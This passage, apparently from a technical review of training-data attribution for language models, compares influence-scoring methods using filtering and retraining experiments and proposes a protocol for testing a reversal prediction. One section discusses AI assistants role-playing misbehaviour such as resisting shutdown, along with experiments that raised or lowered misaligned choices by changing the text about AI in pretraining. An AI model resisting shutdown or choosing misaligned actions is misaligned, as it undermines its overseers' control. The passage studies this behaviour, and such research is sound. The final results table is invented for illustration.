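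This is stronger evidence for influence scores than the detection tests provide, because it measures effects and averages over many training runs. It supports the curvature correction less strongly, since EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient cosine similarity. OLMo's own scores generally worked better for filtering its data than scores from Qwen or Llama models, which suggests that influence scores measure more than how harmful a text looks.

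Paulo and colleagues then mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC, so it would have been clearly better by the standard of Li and colleagues' tests. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

Rosser and Lee got a much less favourable result for EK-FAC in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, used each method to remove 6,000 examples, and retrained.

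| Method used to choose the examples | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than the method based on changes in internal activity, but left twice as many misaligned answers. Its advantage over random removal is about 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points given 800 answers per model, before counting variation between training runs. The two studies used different data and Rosser and Lee removed half of theirs, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that success with EK-FAC in one planted test may not carry over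 to another.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planting examples guarantees that some identifiable part of the data causes the behaviour. Rosser and Lee also studied seven behaviours that appeared when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 ordinary training examples, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest. For most behaviours, no method clearly did better than removing examples at random.

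Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use them less. Models fine-tuned only on coding problems showed many of the same behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out. If so, no small group of fine-tuning examples is responsible, so even perfect influence scores could not identify one.

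Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Removing the examples chosen by a language-model judge or by a classifier of internal activity reduced refusals, and adding such examples to the coding data made refusals return. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes another unplanted behaviour that filtering reduced. During a later stage of training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples flagged by a classifier of the model's internal activity and retraining made this significantly less common.

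## Tests that filter a pretraining corpus and train again

Planted examples suit fine-tuning, where a few dozen texts can change a model's behaviour. Grosse and colleagues' scores concern pretraining, where a model learns an ability such as correct grammar from very many ordinary texts. Because researchers can't plant the source of such an ability, they can instead filter out every sentence that shows it and train the model again from scratch. If the ability disappears, the model had learned it from those sentences, and an accurate method should give them high scores.

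Sindlinger and colleagues did this for four points of English grammar and for facts about the world. Their test has three steps:

1. Use a filter to find every sentence in the corpus that has the property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself".
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, because those answers seem to depend on the removed sentences.
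3. Calculate influence scores for these queries on the full model, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences are ones that the filter found.

They trained models with the GPT-2 design, which had 125 or 356 million parameters, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

### What the filters removed

Each grammar query pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one that is otherwise as similar as possible. A model gets the query right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher log-probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

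| Property | Correct | Incorrect | Full corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |

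Filtering brought accuracy close to chance or below it for three of the four properties. Accuracy on quantifiers after "there" fell much less, by 23 percentage points with 68 million tokens and by 7 with 5.6 billion. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for this property identified only 78% of the relevant sentences, so the larger corpus probably still contained many of them. The filter for questions missed 38% of the relevant sentences, and 38% of the sentences it flagged lacked the property. Such errors also affect the third step, which uses the filter to determine whether a high-scoring sentence counts as a hit.

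To test factual knowledge, the researchers trained a model on English Wikipedia. They removed the sentences that named both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that named only one. A model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right answer first among 5 to 60 candidates for all three wordings of the question. On 3,221 facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

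That small change is the net result of larger losses and gains. The full model got about 660 of these facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong but about 158 others right. The researchers suggest that some gains came from removing competing answers. Without sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model is less likely to name it instead of Prague as the Czech capital. But they trained each model only once and shuffled its data separately, so seed noise probably caused some of the losses and gains. A fact that the filtered model got wrong by chance would still pass the second step, even though the removed sentences were not its source.

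### How many of the removed sentences the scores found

Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so the researchers scored a sample of 5 million sentences. For each one, they calculated

contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence.

Subtracting removes the influence of the words and topic the two sentences share. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property. Gradient similarity ignores curvature. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients of the training texts and the queries. All three methods divide each gradient by its length.

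| Property | Number of queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words that need a negation | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC beat gradient similarity by 9 to 18 percentage points, some of the clearest evidence that the curvature correction helps with pretraining data. TrackStar did best on facts, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences named both entities with a model trained on the general corpus, and 26% with one trained on Wikipedia.

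BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly, because "himself" is the only word that distinguishes the correct sentence from the incorrect one. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else. On facts, the comparison is unfair to BM25, because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves little more than a search for "France". BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

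People tracing an ordinary model output usually have no matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there" quantifiers, questions and facts, but was not enough for reflexive pronouns or words that need a negation.

Many of the sentences that counted as misses still seem relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think these ranked highly because dividing by the gradient's length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

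The results may depend on how a method compresses the gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the training gradients to store and reuse them, whereas Grosse and colleagues compressed only the query gradients. On 16 queries for each grammar point, scores from the two approaches had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75, although both found similar shares of the filtered sentences.

### Removing the influential sentences that the filters missed

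To find out whether sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" matter, researchers have to remove them from the corpus and train again. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports such a test for 15 grammatical phenomena, using five models of 67 million parameters each, trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

The researchers used EK-FAC to estimate each training sentence's influence on a whole set of sentence pairs. Let m be the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. Each pair contributes the loss

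−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−m). The weight is 0.5 when the model assigns both sentences the same log-probability, and 0.05 when it assigns the correct sentence 3 nats more. The scores therefore emphasise pairs that the model gets wrong or only narrowly gets right.

For each phenomenon, the researchers set aside the sentences that showed it directly, then removed the 60,000 sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) that scored highest among the rest. They retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order, and tested it on sentence pairs they had not used for scoring.

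Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* also reports that removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 best matches from a BM25 search, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

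The influential sentences were also specific to their phenomenon. Removing them lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original model, but accuracy on other phenomena by only 0.3 points. Removing sentences useful for learning English in general would have lowered both.

For five phenomena, the corpus contained at least 60,000 sentences that showed the construction directly. Removing a random 60,000 of these did less damage than removing 60,000 influential indirect sentences. This doesn't show that indirect evidence is generally more useful, because the indirect sentences were chosen for their high scores while the direct ones were chosen at random, and many direct sentences remained in the corpus.

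The largest losses generally occurred where the models had not learned the grammar well. Their original accuracy was 55% on one such phenomenon and 31% on another. When a model is nearly undecided about many pairs, a small change can reverse many of its answers, so the number of points lost is a poor measure of the sentences' influence. The study didn't repeat the test with a gradient dot product, so it supports influence-based selection but doesn't show that EK-FAC's curvature correction was necessary.

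### Tracing facts through a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. They used TrackStar to score all 365 million passages for 5,415 factual queries. TrackStar compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. It also reduces the weight of directions that many queries share, since these often reflect the wording of the questions rather than the facts.

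Retraining a model of this size without each set of passages would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained the finished model for one step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They averaged the change over the ten highest-ranked passages for each query. They also used another language model to judge whether a passage stated the fact.

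| Method | Queries with the fact stated in the top ten passages | Average change in the answer's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences with known facts, training on sentences that stated the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while training on the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

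The one-step test favours gradient-based methods, because a gradient comparison is designed to predict the effect of one small step, so the gradient dot product's failure is more surprising. It mostly retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Dividing by the gradient's length accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the curvature correction added little in this test.

Chang and colleagues measured what happens when a model that has finished pretraining sees a passage again, not what the model would have known if it had been pretrained without that passage.

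### Why text that states a fact may not be its source

A passage states a fact if a reader could learn the fact from it. A passage caused the model to learn the fact if the model would have been less likely to answer correctly without it. A passage might do one but not the other for several reasons.

Because popular facts appear in many passages, a web page that explicitly says Paris is in France can still have a leave-one-out effect near zero, as can one of many redundant planted examples.

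Conversely, a passage can make the right answer more probable without stating the fact. The 8-billion-parameter model correctly supplied "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died, but TrackStar's top passage was about a political scientist in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The first name may have led the model to predict an Ethiopian city. Across all queries, 62% of TrackStar's passages contained at least part of the answer, so some of them may have made the answer more probable just by mentioning it.

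The order of the entities also matters, because of the reversal curse. Chang and colleagues counted any passage that stated the fact, and Sindlinger and colleagues counted any sentence that named both entities, in either order. An influence method that correctly gave a low score to a reversed statement would therefore do worse on both tests.

Finally, a passage can score low because the model has already learned it thoroughly. The score then correctly predicts that training on one more copy would have little effect, but it can badly mispredict what the model would know if it had never trained on the passage.

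Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, draw a similar distinction between a text's historical contribution and its value for future training. They note that data which helped form an ability may be redundant later, while other data becomes useful only after the model has learned the prerequisites. Evidence that a text contributed to past training is therefore not evidence that it would help future training, or vice versa.

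### Changing one property of the data at a time

Fact-tracing datasets differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a method works on one and fails on another. BM25, for example, beats influence functions on some datasets and loses on others. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduced a benchmark in October 2026 that varies one property at a time. It uses fine-tuning, which takes little enough compute to repeat for many versions of the data.

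The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They varied the number of documents that taught each fact, the number of facts, and whether the data included distractors, which looked like the test questions but concerned other functions. They trained three models on each version of the data. If N documents taught a fact, a method's recall was the share of those documents that appeared among the N it scored highest.

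As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall on the function task fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. The number of facts mattered less. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name that appeared in both the questions and the documents used to teach it.

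When the researchers examined individual tokens, they found that only a few tokens in each document carried the useful evidence. Ordinary scores averaged these with many irrelevant tokens. They also gave little weight to tokens that the model had learned well, as the following identity shows. If p is the probability of the correct token,

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p)).

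The left side is the gradient that ordinary training uses. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p makes this gradient a hundredth of the one on the right.

The researchers therefore used the gradient on the right and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The changed gradient alone moved one supporting document from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

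They then tested the changes on an existing dataset of real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. When the most documents were removed, the changes increased the loss in accuracy from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. The documents chosen with the new scores were therefore more important to what the models had learned.

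This result also shows a limit of influence functions. The new score predicted the effect of removing documents better because it departed from the local formula. It no longer estimates the effect of adding one more copy, since ordinary training would still include the factor 1 − p.

A pretraining experiment on toxic language also reduced toxicity more by targeting tokens than by removing whole documents. As Matlin and colleagues describe, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic outputs of a 160-million-parameter model to its training data. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33%, but noticeably weakened the model's general performance. Training models to avoid a selected 2% of tokens cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of working with tokens, because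 the researchers also corrected the scores for influence on non-toxic text, and training a model to avoid a token is a stronger intervention than leaving it out.

### Facts and procedures

If a model does not always learn an answer from text that states it, it must sometimes learn from something else. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for these other sources in two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model.

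For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The researchers expected the larger model's figure to be lower because its questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%.

The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to solve the same kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating slopes for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from such documents and did not look up stored answers.

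They considered whether the answers were missing from their sample, which covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained a step of the answer but did not rank in the top 500. So missing answers alone can't explain the result. But these documents may have scored low because the model had already learned such steps thoroughly.

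Ruis and colleagues also ran a retraining test, but on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning and reading comprehension, removed documents according to their influence and trained again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the method, but testing the claim about procedures in pretraining data would require pretraining a model without those procedures.

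### Role-played misbehaviour and text about AI

Grosse and colleagues also traced answers in which an AI assistant played the part of a dangerous machine, for example by resisting shutdown. In the larger models, the influential sequences included science fiction and essays about the risks of AI. For one answer about a superintelligent AI's aims, the most influential sequence in the middle layers contained the argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch. They found no clear cases of copied sentences, which suggests that the model was imitating how people write about AI at a more abstract level.

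The scores imply that a model trained on less of this text should be less likely to act out such behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI.

For one model, the researchers filtered out documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, and repeated other documents to replace them. For two others, they kept the ordinary data and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. The added documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

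| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result fits the attribution. A model trained on little text about AI chose the misaligned action less often, including in the textbook scenarios. But the filter was very broad, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining data, so the result doesn't show that fiction or essays about dangerous machines were responsible for the misaligned choices.

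Adding more text about badly behaved AI gives weaker support, since it raised misaligned choices by 6 points in the article scenarios and had no effect in the textbook ones. Ordinary web text may already contain so many such stories that adding more changes little. An influence function's estimate is linear, so it would not capture this saturation.

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models trained on ordinary data or on extra stories of misbehaviour had little preference either way. Tice and colleagues trained one model on each dataset, and their error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not variation between random seeds. Their models also chose between two written options, whereas the assistant in Grosse and colleagues' queries produced a long answer in character.

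The experiment therefore supports the general claim that text about AI affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI. It doesn't test whether influence scores can identify the texts responsible, because Tice and colleagues changed whole categories of text without using scores to choose them.

The differences between the models changed after Tice and colleagues gave them all the same further training as an assistant. The model pretrained with extra stories of misbehaviour now chose the misaligned action less often than the model pretrained on ordinary data. Influence scores calculated on a pretrained model, like those of Grosse and colleagues, could not have predicted this.

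## How to check a predicted generalisation by retraining

Grosse and colleagues scored reversed sentences, and Berglund and colleagues trained models on facts in one order, but no study appears to have done both with the same model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* comes closest. The researchers scored documents about invented facts and fine-tuned models on them, but did not test whether the models could reverse the facts.

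The protocol described here is therefore a proposal. It combines methods from several experiments and uses the reversal prediction as its worked example.

### Fix the predictions before training

The gain is again the rise in log P(A | B), the log-probability of the name given the description. Training on name-first sentences should produce no more gain than training on the name alone, while training on description-first sentences should produce much more.

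Before training models, the researchers should write down these predictions, the wording of the prompts, the main comparison, the number of runs, and the smallest gain that would count as reversal. Otherwise they could choose whichever comparison agrees with the scores.

The main measure in the reversal test should be the log-probability of the name, because a measure of a general property of the model may miss the effect. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch. In 24 of them, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in a single early batch with a text of their own. Their preregistered measure was how much the loss rises along a straight line between the parameters of two finished models. On this measure, they detected no difference between a passage about a real person and one about an invented person. They found a clear effect only when they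 later added a measure of the loss on the passage itself.

### Score and train on the same sentences

The researchers calculate an influence score for every sentence in the six sets below, then train a separate model on each set.

| Set | Example | Predicted gain | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description first | The director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington | Large | Shows that the training can teach the fact |
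| Name first | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | Same as name only | Tests the prediction |
| Name only | Daphne Barrington | Small | Measures familiarity with the name |
| Mismatched | Daphne Barrington is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" | Same as name only | Measures the effect of the sentence form |
| Unrelated | A sentence about something else | Near zero | Measures the effect of further training |
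| Diluted | 19 name-first copies and 1 description-first copy | Slightly above name only | Shows that the test can detect a small effect |

The main comparison, between the name-first and name-only sets, removes the effect of familiarity with the name. But name-first sentences also familiarise the model with the descriptions and a style of writing. The mismatched set controls for this because it contains the same names, descriptions and sentence forms, and only the pairing differs. It cannot replace the name-only set, however, because a model that could reverse facts would learn the wrong name for each description from the mismatched sentences, which would exaggerate the difference.

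These controls are necessary because training on similar text can have a larger effect than training on the text in question. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, inserted one document from each pair, chosen by a coin flip, and compared the result with the developers' original run. Scientific papers inserted once gained 0.023 nats per token more in log-probability than their partners. But the partners, which were not inserted, also gained 0.042 nats per token over the original run, probably because the model had trained on other papers. Comparing the inserted papers only with the original run would have made the effect look nearly three times as large.

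The description-first set is the positive control. Golovneva and colleagues had success adding text in the missing order, so if this set produces no large gain, the test is invalid.

Researchers can run a second test on the same models by measuring log P(B | A), the log probability of the description given the name. Name-first training should raise it a lot, which would confirm that the model learned the fact. Description-first training should raise it no more than training on the description alone, and checking this requires one extra training set.

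The researchers should compute the scores before the model trains on any of these sentences, because tokens it has already learned well contribute little to a score. They should also score the sentences with a gradient dot product and with BM25, to see whether the curvature correction improves the predictions.

### Choose the comparison that the score estimates

A training sentence can affect a model one way immediately and another way after thousands more steps. Different influence scores estimate different effects, so a fair test has to compare training runs in a way that measures the effect the score estimates.

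| Training comparison | Score that estimates the difference |
|---|---|
| One step on the sentence, starting from the finished model | Gradient dot product, multiplied by the learning rate and adjusted for the optimiser |
| Continued training with and without the sentence | EK-FAC influence score, approximately |
| The whole training run with and without the sentence, using the same seed | MAGIC's exact derivative |
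| The average over many complete runs with different seeds | SOURCE, or influence scores averaged over several trained models |

Strictly, an EK-FAC score approximates the PBRF, and continued training is the closest practical substitute for it.

Under certain conditions, an influence function can also estimate the outcome of complete training runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the derivative through a training run converges to the influence formula if the learning rate shrinks suitably, training settles at a local minimum, and several technical conditions hold. The formula leaves out any movement in directions where the loss is completely flat. The theorem requires long training, but it applies even if the loss has more than one minimum.

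A document's measured influence can depend on whether it is tested soon after insertion or at the end of training. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates gained 0.084 nats per token at their peak, nearly four times the 0.022 gained by documents inserted after update 20,000. The early documents had a larger initial effect because the learning rate was higher. After later training, they kept only 21% of their gain, while the late documents kept 82%, so both groups finished with a gain of about 0.018.

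Speck and Shepard found that, fifty steps after a model saw a passage, its average loss on that passage was about 0.04 nats lower than that of a model that had seen a different passage. This difference appeared in all eight seeds, but the researchers could no longer detect it by the final step, more than 9,000 steps later.

For the reversal prediction, continued training is the best choice, because Grosse and colleagues calculated their scores at the end of pretraining. The six models should start from the same pretrained model and train on the same ordinary text in the same order. The test sentences should replace some of this text so that every model processes the same number of tokens. The researchers should decide in advance how many steps to wait before measuring the gain. They can also measure it right after the first test sentence to check the gradient dot product.

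### Match the number of copies

A score concerns one extra copy of a sentence, so the simplest prediction for many copies is the score multiplied by their number.

Banaei and colleagues found that multiplying the effect of one copy by the number of copies worked well for up to 32 copies of a scientific paper. Training on one copy raised the paper's log-probability by 0.0232 nats per token more than its partner's, so 32 copies should produce a difference of 0.74. The measured difference was 0.73. But this was the effect of a document on its own probability, and the total change was still moderate.

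The effect cannot keep growing in proportion to the number of copies, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. This limit can distort r, the ratio of the reverse gain to the direct gain after subtracting the effect of the name alone from both. Suppose each description-first copy initially adds 0.5 nats and each name-first copy adds 0.02, so that r is 0.04. After 100 copies, the name-first gain would be 2 nats. The description-first gain would be 50 nats without the limit, but if the log-probability started at −10, the gain cannot exceed 10. The measured ratio would then be at least 0.2, or five times the true value.

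The researchers should therefore use few enough copies to keep the direct gain well below its limit. In the worked example, suppose log P(A | B) starts at −20 nats, each description-first copy has a score of 0.25, and each name-first or name-only copy has a score of 0.01. With 20 copies, the predicted gains are 5 nats and 0.2 nats. Repeating the test with 5 and 10 copies would show whether the gains grow in proportion to the number of copies.

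Paraphrases of one fact should stay together in the same set. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on random halves of 1,500 question-answer pairs. For each pair, they compared the average loss of models trained on it with that of models not trained on it. Including a unique pair lowered the loss on it by 1.41 on average. If the dataset also contained four near-copies, including the pair lowered the loss by only 0.50, because most models that had not trained on the pair had trained on some of its near-copies. Yet the models reproduced answers that had near-copies much more accurately, so the smaller difference did not mean that they had learned less.

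### Separate the effect from seed noise

Training on the same data produces different models if the starting parameters or the order of the data change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes over many training runs. Removing an example might change the average outcome, how much the outcome varies, or both. In one of their regression problems, removing one example changed the average most, but removing a different example changed the whole distribution most.

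They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". They trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete, removed individual examples, and predicted the effect of each removal by differentiating through the training run. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds for each removed example.

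A short calculation shows how a perfect method could give the same pattern. Suppose the true effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 1 and seed noise has a standard deviation of 10. If we average n runs for each example, the highest correlation that any prediction can be expected to reach is

√(1 / (1 + 100/n)).

The highest correlation the measurements allow is 0.10 for one run, 0.71 for 100 runs and 0.89 for 400 runs. A low correlation is evidence against a method only if the measurements are precise enough to allow a high one.

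In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) treat influence as a hypothesis test. They ask how easily someone could tell from a model's output whether a set of examples was in its training data. That person could wrongly conclude that the examples were missing or that they were present. Panda and colleagues argue that, after many small training steps, a single number μ describes the trade-off between these two errors. If the outcomes of training with and without the examples follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, μ is the difference between their means divided by that standard deviation.

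For example, suppose a fact raises the log-probability of a name by 0.5 nats on average, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 nat. Then μ is 0.5, and the best guess from one run would be right only about 60% of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.1 nats, μ would be 5 and the guess would be right more than 99% of the time. An influence score in nats estimates the average change, which is 0.5 nats in both cases, so it is not directly comparable with μ.

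Panda and colleagues also point out that two examples can have the same average effect but affect individual runs very differently. Removing one might always raise accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the other raises it by 1% in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. Similarly, an average reverse gain of 0.5 nats could mean that every model gained a little, or that one in ten gained 5 nats and the rest gained nothing. Researchers should therefore publish the result of every run as well as the average.

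Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the examples and hundreds without. Panda and colleagues propose estimating it from gradients collected during a single run, but that estimate would need checking against retraining.

Influence scores can vary with the seed too. When Panda and colleagues moved one image to a different position in the training order, its high score fell sharply. If each seed produces a different pretrained model, the researchers should average the scores over several models. In the worked example, every run starts from the same pretrained model, so one set of scores is enough, but the conclusion applies only to that model.

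### How many runs to detect a gain

Suppose each model trains on 100 facts. For each seed, the researchers average the gain over the facts and subtract the name-only result from the name-first result, which leaves one number per seed. Let s be the standard deviation of these numbers and δ the true difference they want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they need approximately

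n = 7.85 × (s/δ)² + 2 seeds.

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of detection. The added 2 corrects for estimating s from the data. If a pilot study gives s = 0.5 nats, the numbers are as follows.

| True difference | Seeds needed | Runs for two sets | Runs for all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.25 nats | 34 | 68 | 204 |
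| 0.1 nats | 199 | 398 | 1,194 |

Halving the effect requires nearly four times as many seeds. Adding facts can be a cheaper way to increase precision, because

s² = s_run² + s_fact²/F,

where s_run is the variation that affects all the facts in a run, s_fact is the variation of individual facts, and F is the number of facts. If s_run is 0.3 and s_fact is 4, then 100 facts give s = 0.5. Using 1,000 facts lowers s to 0.33 and reduces the seeds needed to detect 0.25 nats from 34 to 16. More facts can't reduce s below 0.3.

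Banaei and colleagues relied on many documents instead of many seeds. The average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations, so they calculated that 13 pairs, which could all come from one training run, would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test. When they compared against an official run with a different seed, the number rose only to 14. Speck and Shepard also found that using the same seed in both runs hardly reduced the variation in their registered measure. They recommend testing more passages, because adding seeds cannot show that a result holds for other texts. In the reversal test, researchers can invent new facts for every seed, so that s includes the differences between facts.

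With very few seeds, even a consistent result may not be statistically significant. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, all five pairs of models changed in the predicted direction. The p-value in a sign-flip test is how often random plus and minus signs would give a result at least as extreme, and with five pairs it can't be lower than 1/32, or 0.031. In a two-sided test, which also allows for an effect in the opposite direction, the minimum is 1/16, or 0.063, so the researchers would need at least six pairs to reach the 5% level.

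### Failing to find a gain

The reversal prediction is hard to confirm statistically because it is a prediction of no difference. A test may find no difference only because it is too imprecise. For example, a single GPT-3 run in Berglund and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed a gain of 1 nat.

Speck and Shepard's results for the end of training illustrate the problem. For the passage about an invented person, the earlier effect was 0.039 nats, and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025 nats at the final step, so they would probably have found the effect if it had persisted at its original size. For the passage about a real person, the earlier effect was 0.044 nats, but the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 0.079 nats, so they could easily have missed the effect even if it had not faded at all.

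To show that a gain is negligible, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin before the experiment, which is the largest difference they will count as negligible. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and conclude that it is negligible only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gain larger than the margin and one against an equally large loss. The test has to cover losses as well as gains because Zhu and colleagues found that the probability of the reverse answer stayed the same or fell during training.

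The margin should depend on the question. In Grosse and colleagues' translation example, the reverse effect was about 10% of the direct effect. A margin of 5% of the direct effect would distinguish an effect of that size from a negligible one. In the worked example, the predicted direct gain is about 5 nats, so the margin is 0.25 nats. If the true difference is zero and s is 0.5, the researchers need about 36 seeds for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With ten seeds, the 90% interval would extend about 0.29 nats either side of the average, so the test could not show equivalence even if the average were zero.

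### Compare sign, rank and size

Suppose the researchers use 36 seeds and obtain the following invented results, in nats.

| Set | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 5.00 | 5.60 |
| Diluted | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Name first | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Mismatched | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Name only | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 | 0.02 |

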